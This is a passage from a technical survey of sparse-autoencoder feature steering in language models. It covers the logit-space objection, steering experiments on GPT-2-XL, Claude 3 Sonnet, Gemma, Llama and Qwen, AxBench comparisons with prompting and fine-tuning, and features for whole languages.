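A reader of the paper raised a different objection in an online forum. Only a nearly linear map separates the activations of a model's final MLP layer from the logits, so an autoencoder trained on those activations roughly decomposes the layer's changes to the logits. It finds directions that the layer uses strongly in only a few contexts. On this view, the base64 feature A/1/2357 primarily represents an increase in the logits of tokens such as "zc" and "qn", and it is active on base64 text because that increase is useful there. This would make the match between the feature's activations and its effects much less surprising.

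This view makes sense of some otherwise puzzling features. A/1/1078 fires on the word "the", especially in materials science writing, which seems a strange category for such a small model to have. Its effect on the output is easier to understand. It raises the logits of words like "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", and the Pile contains many scientific papers in which these words follow "the". The DNA feature's response to `5'-` also fits this view, because DNA comes next. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that every feature they found in the one-layer model can also be interpreted as an "action feature", defined by the tokens it promotes.

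The objection weakens the argument without refuting it. The autoencoder never receives the output weights, but the language model's training adjusted each neuron's input weights according to the neuron's effect on the predictions, which depends on the output weights. A model that predicts Arabic well has to favor Arabic tokens in Arabic text, and any direction that summarizes the MLP layer's activity on such text will tend to favor them too. This still counts as the model using the direction, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the model's own units, because cruder directions might pass the same test.

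The match was not guaranteed either. Most dimensions of the activations have no counterpart in the logits, so an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still get the changes to the logits wrong.

The same reader also offered a reply to the objection, pointing out that other teams had found similar-looking features in the inner layers of deeper models, including in the residual stream. There, a feature's effect also passes through later attention and MLP layers, so it cannot be just a direction in logit space. But the shuffled model showed that it is not enough for features to look interpretable, so the reply also needs evidence about their effects. Cunningham and colleagues provided some in their test with Alice, Bob and Vanessa, where they changed features inside a multi-layer model and measured how the prediction changed.

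In January 2024, members of Anthropic's team reported finding interesting features in the MLP activations of an 8-layer model, in a post on the company's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They still considered it an open question whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". Later that year, Conmy and Nanda ran a test closer to pinning, in which they steered GPT-2-XL with features from its residual stream, as they describe in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*.

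## 2024 to 2026: the same test in larger models

### Steering from the middle of a model

The objection that features are just directions in logit space is weaker for features deep inside a model. In April 2024, Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2-XL with features from its residual stream at layer 20 in *Activation Steering with SAEs*. More than half of the model's 48 layers still process a change made there.

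They started from an existing steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and on "Calm", which makes angry continuations of "I think you're" more likely. They ran the activations for "Anger" through a sparse autoencoder and picked the feature that fired most strongly on the last token, though it made up only 16% of the total feature activation there. Over a range of steering strengths, they counted how many continuations contained a word from a list of angry words and measured how much the steering raised the model's loss on ordinary text. The feature alone gave a better trade-off between the two than the full vector. The count is crude, since "idiot" was on the list but "fool" apparently was not.

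This is fairly strong evidence against the logit-space view, partly because they added the feature at the token "think", but the model's own words came after "you're". A change at "think" can affect those words only through attention in a later layer, so later layers must have used the feature. Conmy and Nanda wrote that the logit-space explanation had seemed much more likely to them before this work.

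Steering toward weddings gave mixed results. The existing vector came from the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The autoencoder found wedding features in it, but also features for "talk", for "constantly" and for the spaces that padded the shorter prompt. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the features they could interpret, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original. Some features that fired on the negative prompt were very important, and Conmy and Nanda weren't sure why. Removing the two directions for spaces did improve the original vector.

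A month later, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, by setting the values of features in its middle layer. One feature in their largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to images of it. When they held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Holding a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

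Their feature for errors in code is a harder test, because its label describes more than a topic the model could mention. Holding the feature high made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output a faulty program would have had without its bug. After a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although the team calls this example delicate. A feature that only promoted words about errors could explain the invented message but not the other two results.

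### Strength and side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, followed these selected examples with a quantitative test of 29 features in the same model, all concerning social bias or political views. The team varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. For every feature, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

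Several features had the effects their labels suggest. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% (apparently percentage points), and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised them by only 3.9%. A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The team concluded that a feature's effect on behavior need not match the text that activates it.

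Some of these side effects may not come from bad features. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic's team found that prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. If the model associates opinions on abortion with opinions on immigration, any method of changing one may change the other. The measurements are also noisy, with only ten sampled answers per question.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using public autoencoders for all 32 of its layers, and found that steering worked. When a coffee feature from layer 18 was raised, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When the feature was lowered, the model described a Swedish breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil without naming coffee.

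The results depended heavily on steering strength. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Raising a tennis feature by 1 changed the answer to soccer, and raising it by 2 changed it to tennis. With a feature for the health effects of coffee, the model wrote about coffee at strength 5, but at 6 and 8 it wrote "a simple cup of hot tea" and mentioned coffee only afterwards. At 8, the grammar also began to break down. Ronge and colleagues show one completion per setting, so the soccer answer could be chance. Some sensitivity to strength is expected, as in the one-layer model.

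Steering also worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. This was an impression from examples, not a systematic measurement. Ronge and colleagues also point out that the range of −5 to 5 for Claude shows only that the model still works there, which would be equally true if the features did almost nothing. This is a fair criticism of the MMLU result on its own, but the abortion and immigration results come from within the same range.

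### Comparison with prompts and simpler directions

The one-layer experiment did not compare autoencoder features with steering directions found without an autoencoder. Wu, Arora and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale in *AxBench* (2025). They took the labels of 500 autoencoder features from each of four layers, two in Google's Gemma-2-2B and two in its Gemma-2-9B. For each label, they steered the model at 14 strengths while it answered ten ordinary instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to calculate the score.

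Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: does it contain the concept ($c$), does it follow the instruction ($i$) and is it fluent ($f$)? The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Averaged over the four places, telling the model to include the concept scored 0.894 out of 2. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615, and ReFT-r1, a steering direction that Wu and colleagues trained on labeled examples, scored 0.543. The autoencoder features scored 0.165, below the 0.239 for the difference in means, which is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. The features scored higher than some other methods, including the directions of linear probes (0.098), which are classifiers trained to detect the concept.

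AxBench measures whether steering is useful, not just whether a feature has its labeled effect, so a feature can produce its concept and still score low. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a "China" feature. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the steered model wrote a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero. The Arabic that interrupted a list of numbers in the one-layer model would have failed in the same way.

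The labels may also be part of the problem. They were generated by an automatic process. Wu and colleagues say this process tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings, so they also picked the feature that best detected each concept in labeled text. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but it did not improve steering, which scored slightly lower, at 0.157.

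Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for a feature. The input score is the share of the tokens most strongly activating the feature that are on this list. For the output score, they raise the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that now ranks highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

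$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

with and without steering, and the output score is the difference.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few of several thousand randomly chosen features scored high on both measures. A feature for a script is more likely to do so. Arabic characters usually follow other Arabic characters, so a feature that responds to Arabic will probably also be useful for predicting it, whereas "primary" rarely follows "primary".

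Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
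| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Part of the reported two- to threefold improvement comes from the rerun, which gave higher scores even before any features were dropped. Within the rerun, filtering raised scores by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. High output scores occur mostly in the last third of the layers, so the filter favors features close to the logits, which the logit-space objection fits best.

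In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the features performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6. Prompting still did better, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the features usually did produce what their new labels described.

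Their selection also required a minimum output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. This suggests that bad labels caused more of the problem than Arad and colleagues' explanation implies. The results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, though, because the 50 best matches are easier cases than 500 features sampled from a list, and prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels. They could not steer Llama 3.1 well with this method.

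It is still unclear how best to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and found that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior does not steer the model best. Features whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behavior tended to steer about equally well. One concept may therefore be split across several features, as base64 was in the one-layer model, and a method that picks only the highest-scoring ones can miss some.

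### Labels that do not describe the effect

Some labels incorrectly describe when a feature fires, and steering can reveal the error. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that responds to the token "coff". When they lowered the feature's activation in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's effect matches its activations well, even though its label is wrong.

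In other cases the label looks right but is a poor guide to how the feature behaves. Llama 3.1 has more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, including three in different layers with the identical label "references to coffee". These three fire on different words and steer the model differently. A feature labeled "pigeons and airborne topics" fires on "Racing Pigeon", but when Ronge and colleagues increased its activation and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at every strength they tried.

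*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied how the effect of steering changes with strength. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, fires on passages in which the model says it has no thoughts or feelings, so the paper labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. Raising the feature reduced that share to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, and the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Given the label, one would expect the share to stay high. Lowering the feature also reduced disclaimers, to 72.9% at −500 and 3.1% at −1,000.

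Much of the philosophical text was poor. At a strength of 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged no problem because it detects only single words repeated many times, not repeated phrases. Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen lowered a similar feature, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the feature's label. But the share written as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, and this text was about as varied as normal. A search of Qwen's 50 top-ranked features found no other coherent switches. This doesn't show that they are rare, because Qwen's text has already degenerated at the strengths where its style changes.

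They also tested random directions as a control. When they suppressed three Qwen features together, with labels about philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, some unrelated answers, such as recipes for tomato soup, turned into templates full of meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. The damage therefore depends on these particular directions, though their labels give no reason to expect it. Random directions still reduced the text's variety by about a third.

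Steering clearly worked in one case from the same study. In Llama 3.1, raising a feature for encyclopedic talk about science and AI put such vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, and 83.3% of the answers were free of heavy repetition.

### Features for whole languages

In larger models, the features most similar to the Arabic-script feature are those for particular languages. Jørgensen and Hansen found some by accident when they noticed that features for countries often made Gemma write in the local language. Raising a "spain" feature led it to write a code example with a comment in Spanish, but the AxBench judge gave no credit for this.

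Deng and colleagues studied such features directly in a paper at the 2025 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. According to *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026), they scored features by how exclusively they respond to one language. Removing a language's features impaired the model in that language but not in others. Deng and colleagues also used the features to improve steering vectors.

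Finding language features in this way takes text in several languages. Wong and colleagues needed only the target language:

1. Collect about 100 sentences in the language, and for each make a string of random tokens of similar length.
2. List the features that fire on all of the sentences.
3. Remove those that also fire on all of the random strings, since they respond to things like punctuation and spaces.

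In Llama 3.1, this usually left fewer than five features per language. The strongest feature for each language fired on that language and hardly at all on the other four they examined. English was an exception. It had few specific features, and removing them had little effect, perhaps because English is mixed up with the model's general concepts.

To steer, Wong and colleagues add up the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ of the selected features, each weighted by its average strength $\bar{f}_j$ in the target language:

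$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_j \bar{f}_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

They scale this vector to length one, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream. Unlike pinning, this adds the same amount no matter how active the features already are.

In the main test, the prompt asks for a translation of an English sentence "into a target language" without naming the language, so only the steering can determine it. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of translation quality based on overlap with a reference translation. The table gives averages over 12 languages and three datasets:

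| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Method of Deng and colleagues | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Difference in means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Language features, Wong and colleagues | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

On Llama, a single feature produced most of the effect. The test closely resembles the original Arabic experiment, with the addition of a count of successes. Arabic is not among the 12 languages, but 11 of them use the Latin alphabet, so these features must do more than switch the script. Leaving out the step with random strings reduced the share of Llama's outputs in the right language to about one-eighteenth of what it was.

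But the advantage over the difference in means is small, and naming the language in the prompt worked better than any steering. Steering did better than prompting in a second test, where the models read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Even when the prompt named that language, the models almost always answered in English. Averaged over the three models, prompting scored 10.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 18.9 for the difference in means and 19.4 for the language features.
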